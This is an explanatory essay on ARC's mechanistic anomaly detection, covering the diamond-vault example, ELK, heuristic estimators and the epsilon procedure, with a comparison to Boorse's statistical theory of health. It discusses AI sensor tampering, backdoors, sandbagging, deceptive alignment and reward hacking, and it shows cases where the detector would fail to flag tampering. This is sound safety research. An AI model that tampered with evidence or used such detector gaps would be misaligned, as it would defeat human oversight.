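# Mechanistic anomaly detection and the "normal reasons" criterion: what kind of norm is it?

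## What does it mean for an output to have the normal reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed safety check for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It flags an output when the system produced it by an unusual mechanism, whether or not the input or the output looks unusual. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI safety, introduced the idea in 2022 in an informal post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the older problem from which the idea grew. Researchers would start with cases in which people are confident that a system behaved well, find out why it behaves as it does in those cases, and then check whether each new output has the same reason.

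Ordinary anomaly detection looks at measurements. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu explained how mechanistic anomaly detection differs. A factory that cannot define a bad widget can still measure its average widgets and hold back any that lie several standard deviations out on two or more measurements. That works as long as the faults affect something the factory measures. Xu was worried about faults that don't. For example, an AI system that killed people and took over every camera and heartbeat sensor could leave normal-looking readings. So he wanted to compare the system's current and earlier reasoning, as well as the results.

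*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the point with an image classifier. The classifier can label a picture "airplane" because it responds to the features of an airplane, or because someone has secretly trained it to give that label whenever a checkerboard pattern appears in the image. The label is the same in both cases, and if the checkerboard is on a photograph of an airplane, the label is also correct.

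### The diamond and the robber

ARC's main example has a diamond in a vault, cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner could use the model to choose a plan for guarding the diamond, by picking one for which it predicts that the diamond will still be on camera. But the footage may show a diamond because the real one stayed where it was, or because someone tampered with the cameras or left a fake. A good model predicts the same footage in all of these cases. Sensor tampering means making the measurements look good without making the measured situation good.

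The model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation that turns one list of numbers (here, the images so far and a planned series of actions) into another (the images to come). Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its calculation. During training, an automatic procedure changes the weights a little at a time to bring the predictions closer to real footage. Since nobody writes the steps, there is no place to look up how the finished network arrives at a picture of a diamond. The input distribution is the range of inputs the network receives and how often each kind occurs.

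ARC assumes a dataset of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and always really does. This is the trusted set, the cases in which people are confident that the model's good-looking behaviour really is good. On this set, the model often predicts that the diamond will still be in view. An image of a diamond takes millions of pixels, the predicted views from different cameras have to agree, and the object has to keep its shape and position from frame to frame. Random pixels would never do this by luck, and Xu called this regularity "a fact that demands explanation".

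One explanation is that the developers trained the model to match reality, and in reality the cameras show this pattern. ARC calls this the "teleological explanation" and sets it aside. After training, the weights determine what the model does with any input, so it should be possible to explain the predictions from the weights and the input distribution alone, without mentioning where the weights came from. This account, which ARC calls the "mechanistic explanation" and writes as π, is the normal reason for the diamond's appearance on camera.

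The content of π depends on the model. A simple model might represent objects as basic and persistent. A more complicated one might simulate physics, representing the diamond as one stable arrangement of atoms among many and deriving its steady image from the photons that bounce off it. In both cases π explains the model's calculation, so any atoms and photons in it are the ones the model represents. ARC wanted something weaker than a proof from the weights that diamonds stay put, which it did not expect anyone to produce. It conceded that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". Its leading candidate was the heuristic argument, a defeasible mathematical argument that estimates a quantity from the structure of a computation without proving the estimate.

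On a new input, the model again predicts a diamond on camera, but this time a robber replaces the diamond between two video frames with a fake that reflects light in essentially the same way. The picture does not change, but π no longer explains it. On the trusted set, two successive frames match because the light in both came from a single arrangement of atoms that hardly changed in between. Here the arrangement did change, and the frames match because the robber noted what the diamond looked like and built something to resemble it. If he had interfered with the cameras instead, π would have failed at another step, because the cameras would no longer be recording light from the diamond.

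According to ARC, a better fake does not help the robber, even if it is a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. Such a replica leaves the atoms arranged as they were before, but ARC says π also covers why the arrangement stays the same. The atoms of a diamond sit in a potential well, a configuration that takes energy to leave, and the well is deep enough that small disturbances don't shift them. The swap was a giant disturbance, and it left the arrangement unchanged only because the robber engineered it that way. ARC therefore suggests that if a robber did keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could plausibly define what he did as "not stealing the diamond".

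This reply depends on how far back π goes. An explanation that stopped at "the atoms are arranged alike in both frames" would also cover the replica. To exclude the replica, π must include the cause of that similarity.

Xu told Filan that the diamond is always a metaphor for a human being who is happy, healthy and alive, and the cameras correspond to whatever evidence people will have of that.

### From asking the model to checking its reasons

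Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) first used the vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge* to illustrate a different plan, which was to ask the model. They argued that a model must in some sense "know" that a camera has been hijacked to predict its footage correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the people asking cannot see the answer. With a reliable answer to "is the diamond still there?", the owner could reject any plan that merely looks good.

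The obvious method is to train an extra component, the reporter, on simple cases where people are sure of the right answers. Two very different reporters would pass this training. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator, which translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. They call the other the human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after watching the footage. In simple cases the person is right, so the two reporters agree. When the swap is too clever for any viewer to notice, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. If the training answers contain mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so scores better than the direct translator.

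Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that works by feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out that such training might produce an honest system most of the time. But anyone who wants a guarantee needs to use something besides behaviour, and the obvious candidate is what happens inside the model.

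Christiano and colleagues had already sketched an approach of this sort, which they called examining the "reasons" for consistency. People expect that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven, and both reporters' answers will fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit it because some structure in the predictor links the diamond's position at one moment to its position at the next. The human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a consistent story that matches the footage. Someone who could trace why the answers are consistent might therefore be able to tell the two reporters apart. The three researchers were probably most excited about this approach, although they admitted that they had no good answer to the question "what are reasons?"

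Over the following year ARC moved almost entirely to this line of work. MAD still looks at the reasons behind an output, but it doesn't require asking the model whether the diamond is safe. It checks whether what makes the diamond appear on camera in the trusted cases is also what makes it appear now.

The 2021 report uses several examples from outside computing to show that what matters is whether a scene looks ordinary only because someone did extra work to make it look that way. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05, but someone swapped it for a lookalike in between. It is wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That is still wrong if they replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, whether or not it is then the same chair. The examples with people are more sinister: a moving picture in front of the camera, human-shaped automata, and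 actors trained to seem happy.

In another example, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". The natural explanation is that he learned the answer and is now recalling it. Suppose instead that a tiny machine has replaced part of Bob's brain, and it computes the answer and drives his neurons to say it. The natural explanation is then false, even though his answer is the same and still correct. We can draw this distinction without knowing how memory works, because "the way Bob usually remembers things" refers to a definite process in his brain, and the machine is a different process.

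ARC wanted the same kind of test for neural networks, one that can pick out the usual process without anyone understanding it. The alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs and what the intermediate steps represent. If a single neuron tracked the diamond, people could watch that neuron. But when ARC announced its 2021 report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and that mapping could be very complicated. Christiano and colleagues were most concerned about models in which the link between the internal calculation and a familiar concept like "diamond" is more complex than the model itself. Someone interpreting such a model can easily invent the concept rather than discover it in the model.

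An algorithm could in principle find π, store it and compare new outputs with it without translating π into human concepts. Xu spoke of fingerprinting the system's reasoning, and people can match a fingerprint without knowing what produced the pattern. Keenan and colleagues justify MAD on similar grounds. They regard completely reverse-engineering large networks as intractable, so they require a detector only to detect that an unusual mechanism is active, and leave explaining what the mechanism does to interpretability research.

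Dropping the human concepts also changes which outputs count as anomalous in some cases. When Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7", Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation even if tiny machines had tipped the relevant neuron, because people have no more detailed explanation of such a choice that the machines would make false. A detector that compares mechanisms could still flag the machines as an anomaly if π described how Bob's neurons ordinarily settle on a number.

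People still have to choose the trusted set and vouch for it. If the set includes successful tampering, tampering is part of the explanation for the trusted cases. ARC also accepted that there was a good chance nobody could find the explanations the plan needs.

### What "normal" can mean

Calling a reason "normal" might mean only that it is common. Under a statistical norm, whatever is typical in a reference population is normal. By that standard, tooth decay is normal in a town where most adults have it, even though it is a disease.

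A dentist would not accept this, because a dentist has in mind what teeth are for. A part's function is what it is supposed to do, and it malfunctions when it fails to do that. One well-known family of theories ties function to history. On these theories, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection preserved hearts for their pumping. Under a selected-effect norm, a part is normal when it does what it was selected to do, so a heart that cannot pump is defective even in a population where most hearts cannot.

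Under an explanatory norm, a case is normal if whatever explains the reference cases also explains it. For example, during heart surgery a patient's blood may circulate at an ordinary rate while a machine pumps it. A beating heart explains circulation in healthy people but not in this patient, so the patient's circulation is not normal under this norm.

ARC's formal idea, with its π, reads most naturally as an explanatory norm, but its researchers also use language that suits the other two. Xu began from the average widget, and ARC at one point describes the basic version of its method as pointing to "the most common cause" of an effect, which sounds statistical. Xu also told Filan that by "normal reason" he often means the mechanisms that were active during training, and training keeps some mechanisms and discards others. The robber's swap doesn't show which standard is meant, because it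 is rare and π also fails to explain it. To separate the standards, we need cases that are rare but harmless, or common but bad.

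## How would a detector check a new output against the normal reason?

ARC states the check in terms of a function f, a trusted dataset D and a new input x*. The function runs the model on an input and returns a single number for whatever property of the output people care about. In the vault example, f(x) could measure how closely the footage that the model predicts in situation x resembles footage of an undisturbed diamond. E[f] is the average score over D. The score varies across D, and π explains why. ARC asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

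Suppose, for simplicity, that the score is the sum of two parts, one from the model's representation of the diamond and the other from its representation of the camera wiring. The average score on D is 50, and nearly all the variation comes from the diamond part. The new input scores 62, which is 12 points above average. If the diamond part is 11 points above its average and the wiring part is 1 point above, the usual source of variation accounts for most of the difference. If instead the wiring part is 11 points above its average and the diamond part is 1 point above, a detector should flag the output, even though the score is still 62.

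A neural network combines quantities over many layers, and the effect of one usually depends on the values of others, so its reasons aren't separated into columns like this. ARC therefore needs what it calls a nonlinear form of attribution, where attribution means dividing an outcome among the things that produced it.

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk about ARC's work, outlined how a detector might check a new output against the normal reason. He expected a system's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output, to differ between doing a task and faking it. His example of faking was a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a yellow ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

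The simplest detector would flag any input whose activations look unlike those on D. Neyman saw two problems with this. It weights all differences in activations equally, although some hardly affect what the model does, and it may miss an anomaly that shows up only in a complicated combination of activations. ARC's plan was to start with an explanation of why the model earns a high reward on D and note which features of the activations the explanation uses. A feature could be, for example, the product of three activations. The detector would then predict the reward on x* from those features alone. If they are enough to predict the high reward the model actually gets, the usual reasons account for it. Otherwise, the reward has some other source, and the detector flags the output.

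In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC lists three steps in this plan: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. ARC considered finding explanations the main technical risk, because it had no simple intuitive argument that anyone could do it efficiently. It argued that a formal definition of an explanation would at least turn this step into a search problem, in which a computer could score each candidate.

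### Estimating without proving

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, described the kind of argument that ARC hoped to use as an explanation. It starts with two quantities, X and Y. We know the average of each, but we don't know how they are related. We can still estimate the average of their product by multiplying the two averages:

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

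This is the presumption of independence. It is a default, and anyone who notices a connection between X and Y can overturn it.

Their smallest example is a logic circuit that takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and produces one output. The last step compares two intermediate values and outputs 1 if they differ. Suppose the inputs are random, and we presume independence at every step. Each intermediate value then has a 3/8 chance of being 1 and a 5/8 chance of being 0. They differ if the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse, so the estimated chance that the circuit outputs 1 is

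(3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47.

But the circuit has only eight possible inputs, and it outputs 1 for two of them, so the true chance is 0.25. The estimate is too high because the two intermediate values share an input and therefore agree more often than unrelated values would. The shared input is a reason to lower the estimate, and someone can point it out without running the circuit.

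Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. A random number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, we should expect about N/(ln N)² prime pairs x and x + 2 up to N. The same argument predicts just as many prime pairs x and x + 1, which is badly wrong, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The net effect of all the known corrections is to raise the estimate for x and x + 2 by about 30%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of these pairs, and a new consideration could in principle still change the estimate completely.

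Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a program that could do this for any quantity, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which can't judge a claim without a proof or a disproof, it always has a best guess, and it revises that guess when it receives a new argument. Their paper lists six properties that a sensible estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

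A true argument can make even an ideal estimator's guess less accurate. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. The best guess for A + B + C is 0. Then someone proves that A is 1, and the best guess rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true total is −1, so the proof has moved the guess further from the truth. The paper concludes that someone who searches for misleading arguments can usually find them.

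We could skip this analysis and run the circuit on many random inputs, but we would learn only how often it outputs 1. The researchers preferred to analyse the circuit's structure because they thought this would reveal something about why the probability is what it is, although they couldn't say precisely how that differs from knowing the frequency. MAD depends on this difference, because a detector that has only a frequency has no mechanism to compare with the new case.

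### Cumulant propagation

For neural networks, ARC's main method of this kind is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise how quantities vary, separately and together. The simplest ones are the mean, the variance (how widely one quantity spreads around its mean) and the covariance (how far two quantities rise and fall together). Higher-order cumulants describe relationships among three or more quantities that don't show up in any pair. The covariance is exactly what the presumption of independence leaves out:

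E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

To presume independence is to set the last term to zero until someone gives a reason for a different value.

In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the method starts with the cumulants of the network's inputs. It uses them and the weights to estimate the cumulants of the first layer's values, then repeats this for each later layer. The estimated mean of the last layer is the estimate of the network's average output. A complete list of cumulants would be far too long, so the method keeps only those up to a certain order. Keeping more of them tends to make the estimate more accurate.

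Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 but considered it inadequate as a general heuristic estimator. For example, when they tried to estimate probabilities for logic circuits by tracking selected correlations, they often got results below 0 or above 1.

ARC still found cumulant propagation useful as a working example because it produces an explanation made of links from one cumulant to another. If a vault has a camera and its diamond sits on a pressure plate, one link might run from the variation in whether the diamond is safe to the covariance between the two sensors. A detector could remove some links and check how much of the sensors' agreement the remaining links explain. ARC thought causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, might provide a different notion of explanation that would also work.

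### Which reasons can the explanation do without?

ARC allows for the possibility that π includes sensor tampering, even though the diamond was really there in every case in D. D is a sample from a wider range of situations, and tampering may have a small probability in that range even if it never occurs in the sample. If the probability is 1 in 2,000, for example, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 61% chance of containing no tampering. The best explanation of why the diamond appears on camera might then include tampering. A detector that accepted every output covered by π would accept tampering too.

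ARC proposes testing the new output against sub-explanations of π, each of which contains only some of π's mechanisms. In the simplest case, the diamond can appear on camera for N different reasons, which operate one at a time and occur with probabilities p1, p2, ..., pN. Some of these reasons may be bad, and nobody knows which. But the people who prepared D were careful, and they are confident that the bad reasons together account for at most a small fraction ε of the diamond's appearances.

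The good reasons must then account for at least 1 − ε. ARC calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it covers at least that much:

(sum of the p's in the set) ≥ (1 − ε) × (p1 + p2 + … + pN)

For all anyone knows, any set that passes this test could be the complete set of good reasons.

When the diamond appears on camera for a new input x*, the detector computes what fraction of this appearance each plausibly good set explains, and keeps the lowest fraction. If some plausibly good set explains none of the appearance, the diamond may be on camera for an entirely bad reason, so the detector flags the case without needing to identify which reasons are bad.

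Suppose there are four reasons, and ε is 0.001. In 60% of cases, nobody enters the vault. In 30%, people enter but don't touch the diamond. In 9.95%, a guard picks it up, dusts it and puts it back. In the remaining 0.05%, someone has tampered with the cameras. The detector has only the shares, not these descriptions. A plausibly good set of reasons must cover at least 99.9% of cases.

| Reason | Share | What the other three cover | An output due to this reason |
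|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody enters | 0.60 | 0.40 | passes |
| 2. Nobody touches the diamond | 0.30 | 0.70 | passes |
| 3. A guard dusts the diamond | 0.0995 | 0.9005 | passes |
| 4. Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0005 | 0.9995 | flagged |

Only two sets are plausibly good: all four reasons, and the first three without the fourth. If the diamond appears because of tampering, the fourth reason, the second set explains none of the appearance, so the minimum is 0 and the detector flags the output. If it appears because a guard put it back, both sets contain that reason and explain the appearance completely, so the minimum is 1 and the output passes. An output that was 70% due to the first reason and 30% due to the fourth would get a minimum of 0.7, and someone would have to decide whether that was too low.

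Leaving out a reason loses exactly that reason's share. An output with a single reason therefore passes only if that reason's share is greater than ε, so whether it passes depends on how often the reason operates.

People can set ε too low or too high. If tampering really had a share of 0.002 and they still chose 0.001, no plausibly good set could leave tampering out, and every case of tampering would pass. If they chose 0.1 to be cautious, the detector would flag the guards as well, since their share of 0.0995 is less than 0.1.

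Suppose there are 199 guards who dust the diamond equally often, and the explanation lists each guard's dusting as a separate reason. Each of these reasons has a share of 0.0995 ÷ 199 = 0.0005. The explanation now has 202 reasons, and a plausibly good set can leave out any one or two of the small ones. When the diamond is on camera because guard 57 put it back, some plausibly good set leaves out guard 57. That set explains none of this appearance, so the minimum is 0 and the detector flags it. The same applies to the other 198 guards. Before the split, the detector would have flagged 1 in 2,000 of the diamond's appearances in situations like those in D. Now it would flag 1 in 10, although the guards' behavior hasn't changed.

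A smaller ε would not solve this by itself. If ε is less than 0.0005, every guard passes, but so does tampering, because its share is also 0.0005. The procedure uses only the shares, so it cannot distinguish tampering from any one guard.

ARC described the same difficulty with larger numbers. In its example, ε is one in a billion, and a billion equally important factors, perhaps different types of object permanence, keep the diamond's image stable. If the diamond appears safe because of one particular type, the detector cannot distinguish this from sensor tampering. ARC considered such false alarms "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable" and suggested two remedies.

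One option is to make ε small enough. In the vault example, people would have to make tampering rarer in the situations D comes from, so that they could honestly choose a lower ε. If they got the share of tampering down to 0.0001, they could set ε at 0.0002. The detector would then flag tampering and let every guard through.

The other remedy is to have the AI propose plans whose reasons for success occur in roughly the same proportions as in D. This presumably helps because people could then test a batch of plans together. If each guard dusts the diamond about as often in the batch as in D, every plausibly good set explains about 99.9% of the batch or more. A batch in which guard number 57 always dusts the diamond would stand out.

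ARC knew that the reasons in a real network wouldn't be separate and add up like this, but it was still "quite optimistic" about applying the procedure to more general explanations. A sub-explanation would count as plausibly good if it explained 1 − ε of the behaviour on D, and the detector would again take the smallest effect on x* that any such sub-explanation accounts for. The arithmetic in the vault example is easy because someone has already listed the reasons and given each a share. For a neural network, ARC would need a method for producing that list, including a way to determine whether something like the guards counts as one mechanism or as 199.

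### Why a sub-explanation may not pick its cases

The procedure also depends on what counts as a part of an explanation. ARC wanted choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can accept or reject any individual case.

Suppose x* is an ordinary Tuesday on which nobody enters the vault. The first reason applies, and it covers 0.60 of the trusted cases. If a set can leave this reason out only by leaving it out everywhere, the remaining reasons cover 0.40 of the trusted cases, far below the required 0.999. Every plausibly good set must therefore include the first reason, so the output passes.

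But suppose a sub-explanation could consist of "all four reasons, except on this particular Tuesday". It would cover practically everything in D, so it would be plausibly good, but it would explain nothing about x*. Anyone could construct an exception like this for any input, so the minimum would always be 0 and the detector would flag every output.

Leaving out a mechanism must weaken the explanation. If an explanation omits a mechanism to avoid accounting for the new case, it must also omit it in every trusted case where the mechanism operates. An exception for a single Tuesday weakens the explanation very little. The 199 guards fall between these extremes, because each guard adds a real but very small term to the sum.

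An explanation with too few parts fails in the opposite way. If π had only one part, and that part included tampering, the only plausibly good set would be π itself. That set would explain every appearance of the diamond, so the detector would never flag anything.

### Where the programme stood in 2026

In 2022, ARC put about a third of its research effort into working out how to use heuristic arguments for MAD, and roughly another third into defining those arguments. It started with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours like the image classifier's trained response to a checkerboard, because they are a clear case of two different mechanisms.

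In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critical account of the plan, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi (2025) reported that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for detecting anomalies from a set of examples, and no idea what one could look like. According to him, ARC often worked on an easier problem called safe distillation, which has a clear definition of an anomaly. A trusted model solves tasks slowly, with long chains of reasoning. People train a second, faster model to give the same answers, but they worry that it behaves well only during training. An anomaly is any input on which the fast model does something different from what the slow one would do. The detector must find these inputs in the time the fast model takes, so it cannot run the slow one to check.

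Matolcsi doubted that ARC could solve even this. In one of his examples, the slow model finds the best chess move by working through every possible continuation, and the fast model is a strong chess-playing AI. A detector would need to explain why they often choose the same move, and then identify when the fast model plays badly on purpose. He couldn't imagine how anyone would match the fast model's activations to parts of an exhaustive search.

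By then ARC had turned to the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at estimating what a network does on average. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ random samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes about three million samples.

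ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network there is a "mechanistic" method that estimates the average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with a comparable amount of computation. The method may use an explanation π of the network, as long as π isn't much longer than the network's list of weights. Because π could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the method to do well on a question chosen at random from a large family of questions about the same network.

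ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and a rough heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 random inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic method would count the 100 known results, keep the estimate of 0 for the other million or so inputs, and get an average of about 0.0001. To reach 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1. If the network does always output 1, the sampling method is much more accurate. ARC accepts this because it believes that such a regularity would have a short explanation, and that a mechanistic method should have that explanation.

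ARC has made progress on this goal for simple networks with its May 2026 paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic layered network, and "random" means that its weights are random numbers, not the result of training. The paper leaves open whether anyone can match sampling in very deep or narrow networks. It describes trained networks as a key challenge that will probably require information about how training went. A random network has not learned anything about diamonds or cameras, so results like these are still far from applying to the vault example.

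ARC researcher Michael Winer described the overall plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself and not for ARC. ARC hopes to record the structure that training adds to a model and use this record to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. MAD is the last of the five ingredients Winer lists for this plan, and he marks it "(Optional)".

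Winer thought a working version of MAD would solve deceptive alignment and reward hacking. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training or testing because that serves a different goal it will pursue later, while a model that reward hacks scores well without doing what its developers wanted. But he wrote that nobody had turned this hope into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone provided serious evidence for it. He couldn't say how MAD would work, and he had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic that it was possible, but ARC had mostly put it "on the back burner" while it tried to understand why models perform well.

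The ε procedure doesn't contradict Winer. It gives definite answers for a list of separate reasons with known shares, but ARC hasn't defined mathematically what these correspond to in a trained network. *MAD Agenda*, an undated personal research page from outside ARC, aims to make the problem more precise by proposing mathematical conjectures that would count as progress on MAD if proved or refuted.

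At the end of September 2026, Winer's overview was still the newest post on ARC's blog. The blog had announced a public contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, to improve ARC's estimation methods for random MLPs. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post that seems to be later than the overview, ARC's returning executive director planned to spend the next six months on techniques for finding mechanistic explanations of what networks do, and on using these explanations "to detect and address misalignment". MAD and estimating the probability of a catastrophe would be two ways to use them.

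## Is the criterion a statistical norm?

The ε procedure passes or flags an output according to its reason's share of the trusted cases. This suggests that "normal" might simply mean "common". In the philosophy of medicine, Boorse made an influential attempt to explain normality through statistics. His *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977) tries to define health and disease without value judgments.

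### Boorse's typical contribution

Boorse applied statistics to what the parts of a body do for the whole. He did not equate being healthy with being ordinary, since red hair is unusual but healthy and some diseases are nearly universal. On his account, organisms have goals, and a part's function is what it contributes to them. The goals that matter for health are survival and reproduction, which the heart serves by pumping, not by thumping.

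His definition has four steps:

1. The reference class is a group of organisms that share a functional design. In medicine this means one age group of one sex of one species, such as girls aged seven to nine.
2. A part's normal function is a contribution to survival and reproduction that is statistically typical in the reference class.
3. An organism is healthy if each of its parts is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
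4. A disease is an internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

A single lucky event doesn't create a function. If a squirrel gets its tail stuck in a crack and so doesn't run under a car, protection from cars is still not a function of squirrels' tails. Unusually good performance is not a disease, so a long-distance runner's exceptional heart is healthy. Boorse accepted that it is a matter of convention how far below average an ability must fall to count as diseased.

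His account also distinguishes between people who perform equally well overall. Suppose neither of two men can lift a heavy weight. One has ordinary muscles. The other is naturally strong but has Addison's disease, so his adrenal glands secrete too little hormone. Boorse counts only the second man as diseased, because his glands work abnormally. ARC similarly looks at the parts that produced an output, not just the output itself.

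### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

ARC wants to find outliers in how a model handles an input, which are different from outliers among the inputs themselves. A model might behave anomalously on an innocuous case from the trusted set, and it might behave normally on a very strange case. The vault provides an example of each combination:

| | Usual mechanism | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|
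| **Usual input** | On a quiet Tuesday, the model predicts a diamond on camera because it represents the diamond as staying put. | On another quiet Tuesday, the model predicts a diamond because it memorised that day's footage during training. |
| **Unusual input** | The power fails and a guard lights the vault with a lantern for the first time. The model still represents the diamond as staying put and works out how it will look. | A robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames. |

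A detector that looks only at inputs would flag the bottom row, while MAD should flag the right-hand column. The two methods disagree about the lantern, which is new but harmless, and about the memorised footage. The memorised footage is also harmless, since the diamond really is there, so an unusual mechanism is not always bad.

A statistical reading of MAD must therefore be based on how often mechanisms occur rather than how often inputs do. Some detectors already come close to this by measuring how far a network's activations are from their typical values.

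### When tampering is common

A statistical norm also needs a population. One candidate is all the data the model was trained on. ARC sometimes calls the trusted set the "training set", but the trusted set can be very different from the data the model was trained on.

Suppose the training data contains 10,000 cases in which the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond. In 4,000 of them it predicts this because the diamond is there, and in the other 6,000 because someone has tampered with the cameras. The developers don't know this. They collect 1,000 trusted cases from a separate, heavily guarded vault where staff check the diamond by hand. None of these cases involves tampering.

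The model now predicts a diamond for a new input because of tampering. Tampering accounts for 60% of the good-looking outputs in the training data, more than any other reason, so a norm based on typicality in that data would pass the prediction. ARC's check would flag it, because tampering plays no part in explaining the trusted cases. The verdicts are reversed for a real diamond, which ARC's check would pass and the typicality norm would flag, because real diamonds account for only 40% of those outputs.

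Boorse's theory has a similar difficulty with epidemics. If a disease spreads until most of the reference class has it, the poor functioning it causes becomes typical and no longer counts as disease under the four steps. In *Statistical theories of functions and the problem of epidemic disease*, Kraemer (2013) developed a new statistical theory in response to this objection. *Malfunctions and teleology* (2017) reviews other attempts to show that a statistical account can distinguish functions from malfunctions and finds them inadequate.

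Boorse had anticipated part of the problem. In 1977 he suggested an amendment that would count any limitation caused by the environment as a disease, even if everyone had it. His example was lung irritation from polluted air. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024), still defending his theory, he called coronary atherosclerosis, a build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries of the heart, a disease even though perhaps nearly all adults have it.

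However, Boorse accepted that under his amended theory a genetic disease cannot be universal. The amendment might help with a robber who interferes with cameras from outside. But ARC also worries about plans in which an AI system arranges the tampering itself. If training built this tendency into every copy of the system, the tendency would be more like a genetic disease than polluted air.

A defender of the statistical reading could reply that the relevant population is the trusted set, not the training data. In the trusted set, every good-looking output is due to the real diamond rather than tampering, so the common reason is also the normal one. Boorse's norm is also relative to a reference class, so there is nothing odd about choosing one.

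A biologist can sort people by age and sex without first deciding who is healthy, whereas the developers choose the trusted cases because the diamond was really there. Boorse discussed a similar problem in medicine, where writers often say that their normal values for things like pulse and blood pressure describe the average healthy person, not the average person. He called this unfortunate for anyone who hopes to define health statistically. An average taken only from healthy people may help a doctor, but it can't explain what makes those people healthy, because selecting them already required another standard. The same is true of averages taken from the trusted set.

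Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argued that Boorse's own theory depends on value judgments. What is typical depends on the reference class, and she argued that Boorse cannot justify his choice of classes by empirical facts alone. If she is right, his classes also rest on a judgment about which people to compare, though this judgment is much easier to overlook than the developers' decision to include only real diamonds.

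### Frequency among the trusted mechanisms

ARC's method still depends on frequency after we choose the trusted set. A good reason fails the criterion if it accounts for too small a share of the trusted cases, as happened with the 199 guards.

ARC considered another case more serious. Suppose the trusted set comes from vaults that nobody tried to rob. Later, someone tries to rob a vault, and the AI system stops him with a clever defence. The diamond appears on camera because it is safe, but none of the trusted cases involved such a defence. ARC thought its detector could probably distinguish the defence from tampering. But the detector might also distinguish it from the ordinary case in which nobody attempts a robbery, and then it would flag the defence as anomalous, just as it flags tampering.

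Including a few robberies in the trusted set might not help. If a clever defence explains 1 in 5,000 appearances of the diamond and ε is 1 in 1,000, a plausibly good set can omit the defence and still cover 99.98% of the cases. With that set, the detector would flag every successful defence.

Boorse's account can treat an ability as normal even if people seldom use it. Blood clots only after an injury, but the ability to clot is typical even among people who are rarely injured, so a haemophiliac who avoids every injury still has a disease. Boorse counts how many members of the class have an ability, while the ε procedure counts how often a mechanism operates. The ability to work out a clever defence resembles the ability to clot, since a model may always have it but seldom need it. Counting abilities as Boorse does would require a population of comparable models, and the developers may have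 only one.

He also accepts rare variants. Few people have type AB blood, but he says that human blood is typically A or B or AB or O, and that no variant is a disease unless it depresses some function far below the average. Developers could similarly combine the guards' 199 separate reasons into "one guard or another dusts the diamond", and every guard would then pass.

But they could just as easily combine tampering with the quiet nights. "Nobody enters the vault, or someone tampers with the cameras" has a share of 60.05%, so tampering would pass too. Boorse can reject a combination like this because he asks whether each variant does its job. The ε procedure uses only the shares, and they don't show which reasons keep the diamond safe.

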